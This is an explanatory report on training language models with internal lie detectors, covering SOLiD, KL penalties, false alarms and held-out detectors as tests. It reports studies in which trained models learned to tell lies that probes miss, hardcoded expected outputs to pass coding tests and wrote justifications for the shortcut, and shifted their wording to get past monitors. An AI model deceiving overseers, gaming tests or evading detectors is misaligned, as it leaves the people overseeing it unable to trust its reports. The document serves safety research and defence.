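The most direct way to use a detector in training is to add a probe's score to the loss, the number that training adjusts the model's weights to reduce. Training then uses the probe's formula to calculate which changes in the activations would lower the score. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post that defends research in this area, notes that this gives training a strong signal about how to break the probe.

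A developer can also use the detector in reinforcement learning, where each answer the model writes gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer lowers the reward of any answer that the detector flags, but training gets no access to the probe's formula. According to the post, it is an open question how much harder this makes the probe to break. One reader suspected that a model trained this way would learn to evade many probes, whereas training through a probe's formula would probably defeat only that probe. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* cites work in which models learned to evade probes in the reward, unless the developer set the probe's penalty high enough or kept the model close to its starting point.

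The least direct way to train with a detector is to use it only when people label examples. It helps decide which of two answers they mark as better, and the developer then trains on those labels without running the detector again. The detector's mistakes still affect the model through the labels. Cundy and Gleave, who studied this use, call it Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, or SOLiD. They point out that giving labellers a "deception alarm" is equivalent. So a team that picks transcripts with a detector and later trains on the reviewers' verdicts is also training with a detector, even if it thinks of the detector as a review tool.

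In each case the developer can freeze the detector or keep retraining it as the model changes. Retraining makes the detector more effective in the short run, but *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* considers it more worrying, because repeated rounds could produce a model whose activations no probe can read. A developer who trains against a frozen probe can probably still build a new probe that works.

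### Reward models, on-policy learning and the KL penalty

People can't label every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on comparisons people have already made. It gives high scores to the kind of answer that labellers preferred. If a detector influenced the labels, the reward model may also learn what undetected lies look like.

In on-policy learning, the subject model writes its own answers during training and learns from their scores. Cundy and Gleave used an on-policy method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question (eight in their runs), and GRPO makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This lets the model try different ways of answering and keep those that score well.

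In off-policy learning, the model learns from answers that someone else wrote beforehand, so it gets no feedback on its own answers. The off-policy method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, explains that DPO learns from the same preference data without a reward model.

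Developers often add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The reward then becomes

reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the reference model's. To estimate it, the developer takes answers that the new model writes and averages ln(*P*new / *P*ref), where *P*new and *P*ref are the probabilities that the two models give each answer. If the models behave identically, KL is zero. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the penalty is large when the new model often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. An honest reference model therefore makes it costly to learn to lie.

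### When a random lie stops paying

Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie a reward of +2, a truthful answer +1 and a detected lie −1. An undetected lie earns the most because they assumed that a labeller who doesn't notice the deception prefers it. If the model lies without regard to which lies the detector catches, the average reward for a lie is

2 × (1 − TPR) − 1 × TPR = 2 − 3 × TPR

This falls below the +1 for the truth once the TPR passes one third. The one-third figure is a calculation from the paper's rewards and not a result of the experiment. For any rewards *U* for an undetected lie, *T* for the truth and *D* for a detected lie, a random lie stops paying when

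TPR > (*U* − *T*) / (*U* − *D*)

The share of lies the detector must catch depends on the rewards for honesty and for detected lies. If an agent can't fix a bug and labellers give it 0 instead of +1 for admitting this, the detector must catch two thirds of lies. If the admission still earns +1 but a detected lie earns −4, the detector only has to catch one sixth.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* makes a similar argument in general terms. Training usually takes the easiest route to a better score, so a detector that isn't very robust can still steer training towards an acceptable alternative that scores nearly as well. If breaking the detector is the only way to score well, it has to be much more robust.

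### The 2025 experiment

Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 invented conversations. Each conversation has a system prompt with several facts, a question about at least one of them, and two answers, one true and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, the assistant works for an entertainment app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

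The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and had five steps.

1. Train the detector. They fitted a linear probe to 2,925 examples with correct labels and used another 325 to set its threshold. The probe read the middle layer at the end of each answer and had an AUROC of 0.993.
2. Label 58,500 pairs of answers. A formula stood in for the labellers and turned the rewards into probabilities. An undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The paper prints 5% for detected lies, but its own rewards give 12%, as *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* confirms.)
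3. Train the reference model to imitate the preferred answers.
4. Continue training from the reference model, either with GRPO and a reward model or with DPO.
5. Question the trained model about conversations kept out of training, and have GPT-4o judge which answers were deceptive. The judge agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

They varied the TPR by changing only the probe's threshold. As the FPR rose from 0% to 25%, the TPR rose from about 35% to 99.8%. The probe caught about 91% of lies at an FPR of 1%, but catching more than 99% required an FPR above 10%.

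### How often the trained models lied

Deception by the models trained on-policy fell abruptly as the detector's TPR rose. When the TPR was below about 70–75%, more than 85% of their answers were deceptive. In one run with a TPR of 57%, the model lied in 93% of 100 test answers, while in another with a TPR of 95%, it lied in 8%. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from FAR.AI, reports deception in about 85% of answers when the detector caught only about 35% of lies. At that detection rate, a random lie earns 0.95, already slightly less than the truth.

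The paper's main text puts the turning point at about 70% in one place and 75% in another, while an appendix gives around 60% for the same reward model. A requirement of 75% would therefore leave little margin.

These models had learned to evade the detector. When Cundy and Gleave ran it on the trained models' answers at the threshold used for labelling, it caught almost none of their lies, though it had caught 57% of the lies in DolusChat. Many of the trained models' lies still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

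Off-policy training was much safer. At TPRs that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic, models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of answers, and their deception rose gradually as the detector got worse. One model trained with a detector whose TPR was 82% lied in 15% of answers. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that no DPO model lied in more than 65% of answers.

Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO mostly learned how often labellers preferred lies, rather than which lies would get past the detector. At a TPR of 70%, the labelling probabilities imply that labellers prefer the lie in about 30% of comparisons. A model that copied that rate would lie in about 30% of its answers, but the on-policy models lied in most of theirs. A developer who inspected the labels would have seen that labellers preferred the truth 70% of the time and might have expected an honest model.

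The original Llama model already lied in about 22% of its answers. In some of these, the prompt said that outsiders had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie, and others were very innocuous lies. A trained model with a deception rate just under 25% is therefore no more honest than the original. The 8% deception rate at a TPR of 95% is an improvement.

### Average detection and the lowest rate training can reach

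When the detector's TPR is between one third and about 70%, a random lie earns less on average than the truth, yet on-policy training still produced models that lied most of the time. Trained models don't lie at random, because training can favour the lies that the detector misses. The calculation should therefore use the lowest detection rate that training can reach.

Suppose three quarters of the lies in a test are about money and the rest are about dates, and a detector catches 90% of the lies about money but only 10% of those about dates. Its TPR is 70%, so the model earns −0.1 on average for a random lie. But it earns 2 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.7 on average for a lie about dates, which is more than it earns for telling the truth. The model therefore does best by being honest about money and lying about dates, and once it learns to do this, the detector catches only 10% of its lies.

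To remove the incentive to lie, the detector has to catch more than (*U* − *T*)/(*U* − *D*) of the kind of lie it catches least often. With the paper's rewards, the detector in this example would have to catch more than a third of the lies about dates, however many lies about money it caught. A harsher penalty can also help. For example, a reward of −10 for a detected lie would lower the average reward for a lie about dates to 0.8. But no penalty will deter the model from a kind of lie that the detector never catches.

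No imperfect detector can meet this standard if it is taken strictly. A frozen probe with a fixed threshold always classifies the same answer the same way, so a lie that passes once will pass every time. If even one such lie exists for a question, the lowest possible detection rate for that question is zero. The honest models in the experiment came from runs in which training didn't produce enough of these lies, or in which telling them didn't increase the reward.

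Finding lies that the detector misses depends on the reward model, which has to predict from an answer's text whether the detector would have flagged it. If it gives a lie a probability *p* of passing, the expected reward is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. This exceeds the +1 for the truth only if *p* is above two thirds. When the detector catches 90% of lies, a lie starts with a 10% chance of passing, so the reward model needs clues in the text that multiply the odds of passing by more than 18. In general, this threshold is 2 × TPR/(1 − TPR), where TPR is the share of lies the detector catches. The table, also calculated from the paper's rewards, shows how steeply the threshold rises with TPR.

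| Detector's TPR | Average reward for a random lie | Factor by which clues must raise the odds of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 18 |
| 99% | −0.97 | 198 |

A higher TPR therefore protects the model from learning to lie, even though some lies still go undetected. It also leaves fewer undetected lies in the reward model's labelled training data. About 17,500 of the 58,500 deceptive answers go undetected at a TPR of 70%, compared with about 5,900 at 90%.

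Cundy and Gleave tested how much the reward model matters by building a stronger one, trained on the exact rewards and not just on which answer scored higher. When the detector's true positive rate (TPR), the share of lies it catches, was about 60%, this reward model identified about 70% of the lies the detector missed. This share fell to about 55% at a TPR of 70%, about 35% at 88%, and nearly zero close to 100%. On-policy training with the stronger reward model generally produced more deception at a given TPR, and models became mostly honest only above a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model in the same appendix.

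They doubt that recognition alone explains the results. As the TPR fell from 88% to 70%, the reward model's recognition of undetected lies rose by a little over half, while the trained models' deception rate rose from about 25% to about 90%. The two-thirds cutoff may account for some of this jump. A modest improvement in the reward model could push many lies past the cutoff at once, and on-policy training would then concentrate on those lies. Nobody has tested this explanation.

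A developer can't measure the lowest reachable rate on an ordinary test set, because nobody selected the lies in it for passing the detector. The developer has to do a trial run, training a model with the detector and then measuring how many of that model's own lies the detector flags. This requires some other way to tell which answers are lies. In DolusChat, a judge can compare each answer with the facts in the prompt.

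### What the KL penalty changed

The penalty for drifting made a large difference when the detector was mediocre. With a TPR of about 68%, the on-policy models' deception rate fell from a peak of 95% to 25% as the penalty's weight, β, rose from 0 to 0.5. When β was below 0.05, around 90% of their answers were undetected lies. With a TPR of about 91%, changing β had much less effect.

A formula from Lambert helps explain the difference. If training reaches its optimum, the trained model's odds of choosing one answer over another are the reference model's odds multiplied by *e* raised to the power (difference in reward)/β. An undetected lie earns one point more than the truth, so training would multiply the odds of such a lie over the truth by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference model told an undetected lie in 5% of its answers and the truth in the rest, the trained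 model would lie undetected in 28% of its answers at β = 0.5 and in nearly all of them at β = 0.1.

These figures assume that the reward model can predict exactly which lies the detector misses. If it could, weakening the penalty would have produced mostly deceptive models at a TPR of 91% too. It had much less effect there, so Cundy and Gleave infer that those models stayed honest mainly because the reward model hadn't learned from the few undetected lies. They expect reward models built on larger language models to learn from fewer examples, which would raise the TPR needed to prevent evasion even with the same detector.

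With DPO, changing β made no significant difference. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the deception rate stayed below 10% even with an extremely weak penalty.

### Why developers might use a detector anyway

SOLiD doesn't remove the incentive to lie, since an undetected lie still earns the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave nevertheless expect developers to adopt something like it, because it reduces the number of expensive checks when lies are uncommon. Suppose a developer has 120,000 answers, a tenth of them lies, and needs 300 lies to train a detector that catches 80% of lies at an FPR of 5%. Finding the 300 lies takes about 3,000 checks, and the detector then flags another 15,000 answers for checking.

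If the developer instead used those 18,000 checks on randomly chosen answers, they would catch only 15% of the lies. The average reward for a lie would be about 1.5, and the model would learn to lie. With the detector, the average is −0.4, provided the model doesn't learn to evade it. In the experiment, half the answers in the data were lies, and the detector flagged so many answers that the same number of random checks would also have made lying less rewarding than honesty.

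A variant called SOLiD-Defer rejects every flagged answer without review. With 60,000 lies, 60,000 truthful answers, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, this would save 48,600 checks. Early results were similar to the standard version's until the TPR passed 90%. Deception then began to rise again, and one model trained at a TPR of 95% lied much more than the others. False alarms had also become more common by then. They penalise honest answers in this version, and Cundy and Gleave suspect that they also give the reward model extra information about how the detector works.

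### The four recommendations

Cundy and Gleave conclude that labelling with a lie detector is safest under four conditions: the detector catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data, the developer uses off-policy methods, a strong penalty keeps the model close to an honest reference model, and additional monitors kept out of training check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

The 90% figure is somewhat above the turning point in the experiment, but it is still an average. The words "on relevant data" matter because its probe was trained on the same kind of lie it later labelled. At an FPR of 2%, the largest FIBS probe caught more than 90% of lies on only one of eight model organisms. A developer who has every flagged answer checked could accept a higher FPR and catch more lies, since a false alarm would then cost money but not penalise honesty.

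On-policy methods generally produce better models than off-policy methods. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, describes one comparison on a visual navigation task whose rules changed after training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitating fixed examples cut it to 1.3%. Imitation is a different off-policy method from DPO, but the result suggests why developers are reluctant to give up on-policy learning.

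The same lecture cites evidence that on-policy learning tends to stay close to the original model even without a KL penalty. Among solutions that score equally well, it favours those nearest the original model. This tendency doesn't favour honesty in SOLiD, where undetected lies score higher than the truth, so an explicit penalty is still needed. In the experiment, weak penalties led to more lying.

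The advice to keep a strong penalty also conflicts with recent practice. According to Lambert, most training on human preferences still used a KL penalty in 2026, but leading recipes for training agents had dropped it. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no reference model. In Lambert's work on terminal agents, a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out.

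Lambert's explanation is that these recipes rely on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, and models are much less prone to exploit those than a reward model's scores. A program cannot verify a lie detector's verdict. A developer who added a detector to such a recipe would be combining an imperfect detector with on-policy learning and no KL penalty, the combination that produced the most evasion in 2025.

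### Limits of the experiment

All the results come from one dataset, DolusChat. Cundy and Gleave expect the same factors to matter elsewhere but the turning point to differ, so a developer should treat 70–75% as specific to this dataset and these rewards. The models were also small, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size, although all three models became mostly honest when the TPR exceeded 90%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* has since reproduced the basic finding on much larger models.

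Every lie in DolusChat contradicts a fact in the prompt. This makes the labels reliable, but the dataset leaves out lies about a hidden goal or about knowledge that appears nowhere in the conversation. A labeller who could read the whole prompt could find the lies in DolusChat without a detector, so the experiment simulates labellers who prefer any lie the detector doesn't flag. Real labellers would notice some of those lies, which would reduce the reward for lying, but they would also misjudge some of the answers the detector sends them for review.

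The simulated labellers judged answers only on honesty and whether the detector flagged them. In real training, answers also differ in usefulness, which Cundy and Gleave note that DolusChat does not measure. The gain from an undetected lie would therefore vary by task. It would probably be largest on tasks the model can't do, where the honest answer is to admit failure. A developer should measure the TPR on those tasks separately.

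## Using a detector in training: larger models, new data and false alarms

Cundy and Gleave trained small Llama models to be honest, using a detector trained on the same kind of lie it later had to catch. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, FAR.AI's follow-up, tested whether this still works when the models are larger or the detector was trained on different data. It covered five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 600 million to 32 billion. Larger models lied less often after training. But detectors trained on different data raised more false alarms, in some cases enough to cancel most of the reduction in human checks.

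### What changed with size

The team kept DolusChat, the 2025 reward values and on-policy learning. They adjusted the KL penalty during each run so that every model ended up about equally far from its reference model, because a fixed penalty lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts.

With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the 1B Llama's answers after training and 14% of the 405B Llama's, though the 405B figure comes from a single run. Undetected lies clearly declined with model size for Llama at TPRs of 80% or more and for Qwen at 90% or more. Below those rates, they declined little with size. In a variant where the models wrote their own training answers, Llama 70B deceived in 78% of test answers after training with a detector that had a TPR of 60%.

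The team could not predict how model size would affect the results. Larger models are easier to probe. The detectors had AUROCs above 0.98 on every model, and false alarms tended to fall with size. But larger models also make better reward models, which learn more precisely that labellers prefer undetected lies. At TPRs of 80% or less, the reward models' preference for undetected lies grew with size.

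The reference models offset this, because larger ones lied less and the KL limit kept the trained models close to them. Across the study's conditions, the reference model's rate of undetected lies predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for such lies did. Part of the favourable trend therefore comes from how honest the models were before on-policy training. Before this training, the smallest models deceived in around 80% of answers and the largest in under 20%. Some of the smallest models' deceptive answers may be honest mistakes, since small models often invent details.

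### How 99% detection can leave 14% undetected

The detector caught 99% of the lies in DolusChat, which other models wrote before training began. The 14% is the share of the trained model's answers that were undetected lies, after training had favoured answers that the detector let through. If the detector had caught 99% of the trained model's lies, undetected lies could have made up at most 1% of its answers, even if every answer had been a lie.

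The detector's weakness on unprompted lies also matters for training. When the original Llama models wrote answers to DolusChat questions, the detector flagged 9% of the unprompted lies from the 8B model and 2% of those from the 70B model. At those rates, lies earn more than the truth on average, so training would not discourage them. The team points out that many of these lies were subtle. In one case, the "deceptive" answer admitted a security failure in nearly the same words as the truthful one.

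Some of the 14% comes from how the team counted undetected lies. To compare runs, they treated a lie as undetected if it scored below 0.999, whatever threshold they had used in training. One trained Qwen model told a user that an airline had received a severe safety violation, although its prompt explained that a hacker had spread this story. The answer scored 0.900, so it counted as undetected. A threshold low enough to catch 99% of the lies in DolusChat would probably have caught some of these undetected lies.

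The judge that labelled the answers also counted omissions and evasive wording as deception. For example, when a curator asked whether the collection was ready for a gala, a museum's assistant praised a new desk but didn't mention that a prized Ming vase was probably counterfeit. That answer misleads the curator but may contain no lie in the sense used here. Of 200 answers from an 8B model trained with a detector whose TPR was 70%, this judge labelled 74.0% as deceptive, while a judge with simpler instructions labelled 57.5% as deceptive.

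Training mostly changed what the models said, and a change in how they represent lies probably doesn't explain the lies the detector missed. The detector had read the original model's activations, so the team fitted a new probe to the trained model's activations and measured again. The rate of undetected lies stayed the same, within the variation between runs.

### False alarms when the data change

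A developer often has no labelled lies from the task at hand and has to train the detector on other data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tested this with MASK and with TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple true and false statements. Both detectors produced models about as honest as those produced by a detector trained on data from the task itself, but they raised many more false alarms. FAR.AI's summary of the paper gives the false positive rates at a true positive rate of 90%.

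The last two columns of the table are calculated values. They assume that 10% of 100,000 answers are lies and that the developer has people check every flagged answer.

| Subject model and detector's training data | FPR at 90% TPR | Honest answers flagged | Share of checks spent on honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, matching data | 0.3% | 270 | 3% |
| Qwen, matching data | 1.9% | 1,710 | 16% |
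| Llama, MASK | 3.7% | 3,330 | 27% |
| Llama, TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 12,600 | 58% |
| Qwen, MASK (lower figure) | 43% | 38,700 | 81% |
| Qwen, MASK (higher figure) | 67% | 60,300 | 87% |

All six detectors catch the same 9,000 lies, but the developer pays for 9,270 checks in the first row and 69,300 in the last. Raising the threshold would reduce the cost but let more lies through, which is how on-policy training goes wrong. A TPR requirement for training therefore also needs an FPR limit, measured on the data used in training.

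False alarms depend on the source of the text as well as its topic. At high TPRs, a detector trained on DolusChat's original answers flagged more than half of the truthful answers that the 8B Llama wrote to the same questions. The original answers are shorter and cleaner, so the detector's training data may not have included the clutter in a smaller model's writing. Training the detector on the subject model's own answers kept the FPR much lower. A developer who fine-tunes a model on its own answers should train the detector on those answers too.

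### When the developer rejects every flagged answer

False alarms have a different cost in SOLiD-Defer, the variant that rejects flagged answers without a check. A truthful answer then earns +1 if it passes and −1 if the detector flags it, for an average of

(1 − FPR) − FPR = 1 − 2 × FPR

A random lie still earns 2 − 3 × TPR. Lying at random stops paying when

TPR > (1 + 2 × FPR) / 3

The thresholds below are calculated from the reward values, not measured in an experiment. At a false positive rate of 2%, the detector must catch more than 34.7% of lies, slightly above the one third needed when honest answers always keep their reward. At a false positive rate of 43% it must catch more than 62%, and at 67%, more than 78%.

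A lie that always passes the detector still earns a reward of 2. That is 1.04 more than the average honest answer at an FPR of 2%, and 1.86 more at 43%. False alarms increase the incentive to evade the detector, even when lying at random clearly earns less than honesty.

The averages can also hide clusters of false alarms. Suppose the detector flags 2% of honest answers overall but nearly every admission that a task failed. Each admission receives a reward of about −1, so the model learns not to make them. The developer should therefore measure the FPR separately for the honest answers that training is meant to encourage.

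In the experiment, rejecting flagged answers worked better than these concerns suggest. With matching data, it produced models about as honest as the standard version did once the TPR reached 90%, partly because false alarms stayed rare. For the 8B Llama, even a threshold that caught every lie flagged only 10.3% of honest answers. The team then used a MASK detector that caught 99% of lies but flagged about half of the honest answers. Models trained with it were still no more deceptive than those trained with the standard version, and the rise in lying that Cundy and Gleave had seen at a TPR of 95% did not recur.

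The formula is consistent with this result, since an FPR of 50% requires a TPR of only 67%. The labels did get noisier, because the choice between two answers is random when the detector flags both. If flags are independent, the labels would favour the truthful answer in about 69% of pairs instead of 87%. The team suggests that the detector may have flagged plainly honest answers less often than doubtful ones, which would have pushed the model towards plain honesty, but it didn't test this.

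The test didn't measure whether the models became less useful, and every comparison paired a truthful answer with a lie. In ordinary training, a developer would often compare two honest answers, and a false alarm would then wrongly reject one of them. According to FAR.AI's summary, the method's success depends on a low false positive rate, which is a sensible condition for training on data other than DolusChat.

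### Training on answers that a program can check

Preference learning is becoming a smaller part of training as developers turn to rewards that a program can verify. A model can still cheat if the program's tests are incomplete, and it can lie about it.

FAR.AI studied this in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), using coding tasks in which models learned to pass tests without solving the problem, by writing the expected answers directly into their programs. According to *The Deception Problem*, a FAR.AI newsletter, models that learned to cheat this way came to believe that doing so was honest. When training also penalised models for triggering a lie detector, some learned to write convincing justifications for the shortcut.

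If a model believes that the shortcut is legitimate, it is not lying when it says it solved the task honestly, and a perfect lie detector would not flag the statement. So the developer also needs a direct check for the cheating, however high the detector's TPR is.

Models stayed honest when training penalised detected lies heavily and, as in preference learning, kept them close to an honest original.

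Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show how such rewards can teach lying when no detector is involved. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program has a bug. If it answers "buggy", it earns *r*, but only if it supplies an input on which the program fails. If it answers "correct", it earns *b* without any check. When a fraction *p* of its attempts to expose a bug succeed, honesty about buggy programs should survive if

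*p* × *r* > *b*

One of their code models succeeded in 73.5% of attempts, so if the reward for answering "correct" is 1, the reward for a proven bug has to be more than 1.36. No run that met this condition ended with the model calling nearly everything correct. Rewards far above this minimum caused the opposite error. When the success rate times the reward for a proven bug was three times the reward for "correct", two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs by the end of training. Heavy penalties for detected lies might likewise lead a model to confess faults it doesn't have, so a developer should also test for false confessions.

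Bottman and Oblomkov also fitted a probe before training and left it unchanged. The probe classified claims by whether they followed from a set of rules, and the researchers tested it on ten models trained to say that almost every claim did. Its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so the models still represented the difference between true and false claims. But at the original threshold, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the false claims as true. Ordinary training had made the threshold useless, even though it gave the models no incentive to evade the probe.

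### Whether models readily hide information from probes

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team argues that during typical reinforcement learning, it will be harder for a model to hide from a probe than to fool a text monitor. They give two reasons. First, the model needs its internal representations to do its work. Learning entirely new ones late in training is difficult, and suppressing old ones tends to make the model less capable. Second, ordinary training puts less pressure on internal features than on the text, because the text earns the reward.

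The contrary evidence is strongest when models are trained directly on the probe's score. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* cites earlier work in which models kept an unwanted behaviour while learning to lower the score a monitor gave their internals. Critics add that including the probe's score in the reward only delays this outcome, and that the encouraging experiments were short compared with the training of a leading model. Reinforcement learning can find and reinforce answers that are very rare at first, so a longer run gives it more chances to find a lie the probe misses.

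Two studies suggest that the information a probe detects usually survives training against it, even if the original probe stops working. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained models against probes for toxic language and found that new probes fitted afterwards consistently regained high accuracy. The original probes kept working after preference training with DPO but not after supervised fine-tuning. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fitting a new probe after every update kept harmful content detectable by a simple linear probe. Neither study concerned lies, and toxic language is easy to recognise from the text alone, so a model gains little else by suppressing a toxicity probe.

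Another way to prevent hiding is to run the probe on a model that isn't being trained. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) rewarded Gemma 3 12B for correcting its factual errors, using probes that read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model could influence the score only through its text. The complete system hallucinated 58% less, though only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. SOLiD's detector also reads the original model, so it has the same protection.

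Such protection doesn't prevent evasion through wording. Cundy and Gleave found that their probe relied partly on superficial features and that a person could mislead it with a handwritten answer. The evasive models in their experiment and the self-justifying models in the *Atlas* got past detectors by changing what they wrote. FAR.AI may well be right that information about lying tends to stay readable inside a model, but a developer who trains against a detector needs it to catch the lies that training selects, which is a harder requirement.

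### Checks before training

A developer has to test how a detector fares when someone trains against it, because they can't count on published detectors to come with this evidence. FAR.AI asked researchers at a February 2026 workshop whether work on a detector should document it. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), two voted to require it, five called it nice to have and nine chose neither, mainly because they saw it as a separate research question.

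1. Have the subject model answer a sample of the training prompts, label the answers, and measure the TPR and FPR on them. Report unprompted lies and admissions of failure separately.
2. Work out the average reward for an honest answer and for the kind of lie the detector catches least often. If the lie earns more, change the rewards or the detector before going on.
3. Measure how often the reference model lies. Making it more honest may help as much as improving the reward model.
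4. Give the reward model pairs of honest answers and undetected lies on the same prompts. If it scores the lie higher more than half the time, on-policy training will reward evasion.
5. Run a short trial of the whole procedure several times. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, runs near the threshold that differed only in their random seed ended in different places.

### Signs that evasion has begun

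The number of flags falls both when a model becomes honest and when it learns to evade the detector, so a drop in flags does not by itself show that training is working. To tell these cases apart, the developer also needs someone to regularly judge the model's answers to prompts where the truth is known, without seeing the detector's scores.

| What the developer observes | What it probably means |
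|---|---|
| Fewer flags and fewer lies | The model is becoming more honest |
| Fewer flags but as many lies, or more | The model is evading the detector |
| Reward rises while honesty falls | The reward model favours undetected lies |
| A newly fitted probe catches lies that the old one misses | The activations have shifted, and the old probe or its threshold is out of date |
| Both probes miss the same lies | The model is telling lies of a kind that neither can recognise |
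| More honest answers raise flags | The model's answers no longer resemble the detector's training data |

The wording of the answers can give an earlier warning. In the scaling study, an algorithm gave poor communities less than their share, and one trained model described it as having "operational constraints". If a model's answers grow vaguer about bad news, or it begins to argue that a shortcut is acceptable, its answers deserve a closer look even if the count of outright lies hasn't changed. The judge needs instructions to look for these changes. The study used two sets of judging instructions, which led to different verdicts on 33 answers from one trained model. A person who didn't know which set had produced which verdict agreed with the stricter set on 28 of them.

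If a model drifts much further from its reference model than the one in the trial did, that is another sign that it may have learned to tell lies the detector misses. When the team fixed the KL penalty instead of adjusting it, models trained with weaker detectors drifted further, because the reward for undetected lies outweighed the penalty.

Small changes in the measured lie rate may be chance. With 200 test prompts and a true lie rate of 10%, the measured rate will typically vary by about 4 percentage points either way. A fall in honesty can also be temporary. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's settings, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In runs where the reward ignored whether the model's proofs were valid, honesty fell and did not recover. A developer who sees honesty fall should keep a copy of the model from before the fall and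 find out which lies are earning the reward before deciding whether to continue training.

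## Keeping a detector out of training so that it can test the result

A developer with one good lie detector can use it to train the model or save it to test the finished model. Using the same detector for both rarely works, because a model that learned to evade it in training will also pass the final test. A detector kept out of training for this test is called a held-out detector. The drawback of holding it out is that the test is useful only if the developer is prepared to discard a model that fails.

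### The same test used in two ways

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post about which detectors to use in training, summarises an example that Matt MacDermott gave in March 2025 to illustrate the choice. Suppose 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, one with the goals its developer intended. Suppose also that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. With a lie detector, the developer could ask the model about hidden goals, and the model would pass if it denied having any and the detector did not flag the denial.

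| | Aligned | Misaligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attempts | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Pass the test | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Fail the test | 1 | 81 | 82 |

If the developer runs the test only after training and replaces every model that fails with a newly trained one, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass, nearly every model will pass and only about 10% will be aligned.

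If developers use the detector only as a test, they replace each of the 81 misaligned models that fail with a fresh attempt, which is no more likely than the last to be misaligned in a way the test misses. A training penalty instead keeps changing the same model until it passes, and training will probably hide the problem if hiding it takes a smaller change than fixing it.

A developer who keeps the detector for testing needs an average of about 5.6 training attempts to get one pass (100/18), and there is a 14% chance that the first ten all fail. Few developers could afford that many full training runs. Repeating only the last stage of training would cost much less, but it may leave the cause of the failure in place.

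Real detectors would often do worse than the test in the example. At the FIBS probe's median rates on model organisms (a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 2%), a passing model would have a 15% chance of being aligned. At the probe's rates on Bird Labs, the organism on which it performed best, the chance would be 64%.

### Adding a second test

Suppose the developer saves two tests of the same quality. If their errors are independent, 8.1 of the 10 aligned models pass both, but only 0.9 of the 90 misaligned ones do. A model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned, and it takes about 11 attempts to get one. If the tests always make the same errors, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 50%. If the errors partly overlap, so that half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, the chance is 64%.

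The developer could also train on the first test and save the second. If training only teaches models to pass the first test, a model that passes the second has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 90% if both tests are saved and the model passes both. Training on the first test would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% to match that 90%. It would then also take fewer attempts, with a model passing about once every two attempts. But if that training also caused the second test to miss half of misaligned models instead of a tenth, the share of aligned models would have to reach 83% to match the 90%.

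### Where the example is too hopeful

Aligned models may be much rarer than one in ten, and tests may be weaker. MacDermott accepts that if 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

Training attempts may also succeed or fail together, since one team using similar data and methods will tend to repeat its mistakes. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that the team's approach always produces aligned models and a 90% chance that it never does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a first failure is evidence that the approach doesn't work, so the chance of being aligned falls to 10% for a model that passes on the second attempt and about 1% for one that passes on the third. A developer who keeps retraining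 until a model passes ends up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as without a test. After a failure, the developer should look for the cause and change the approach before trying again.

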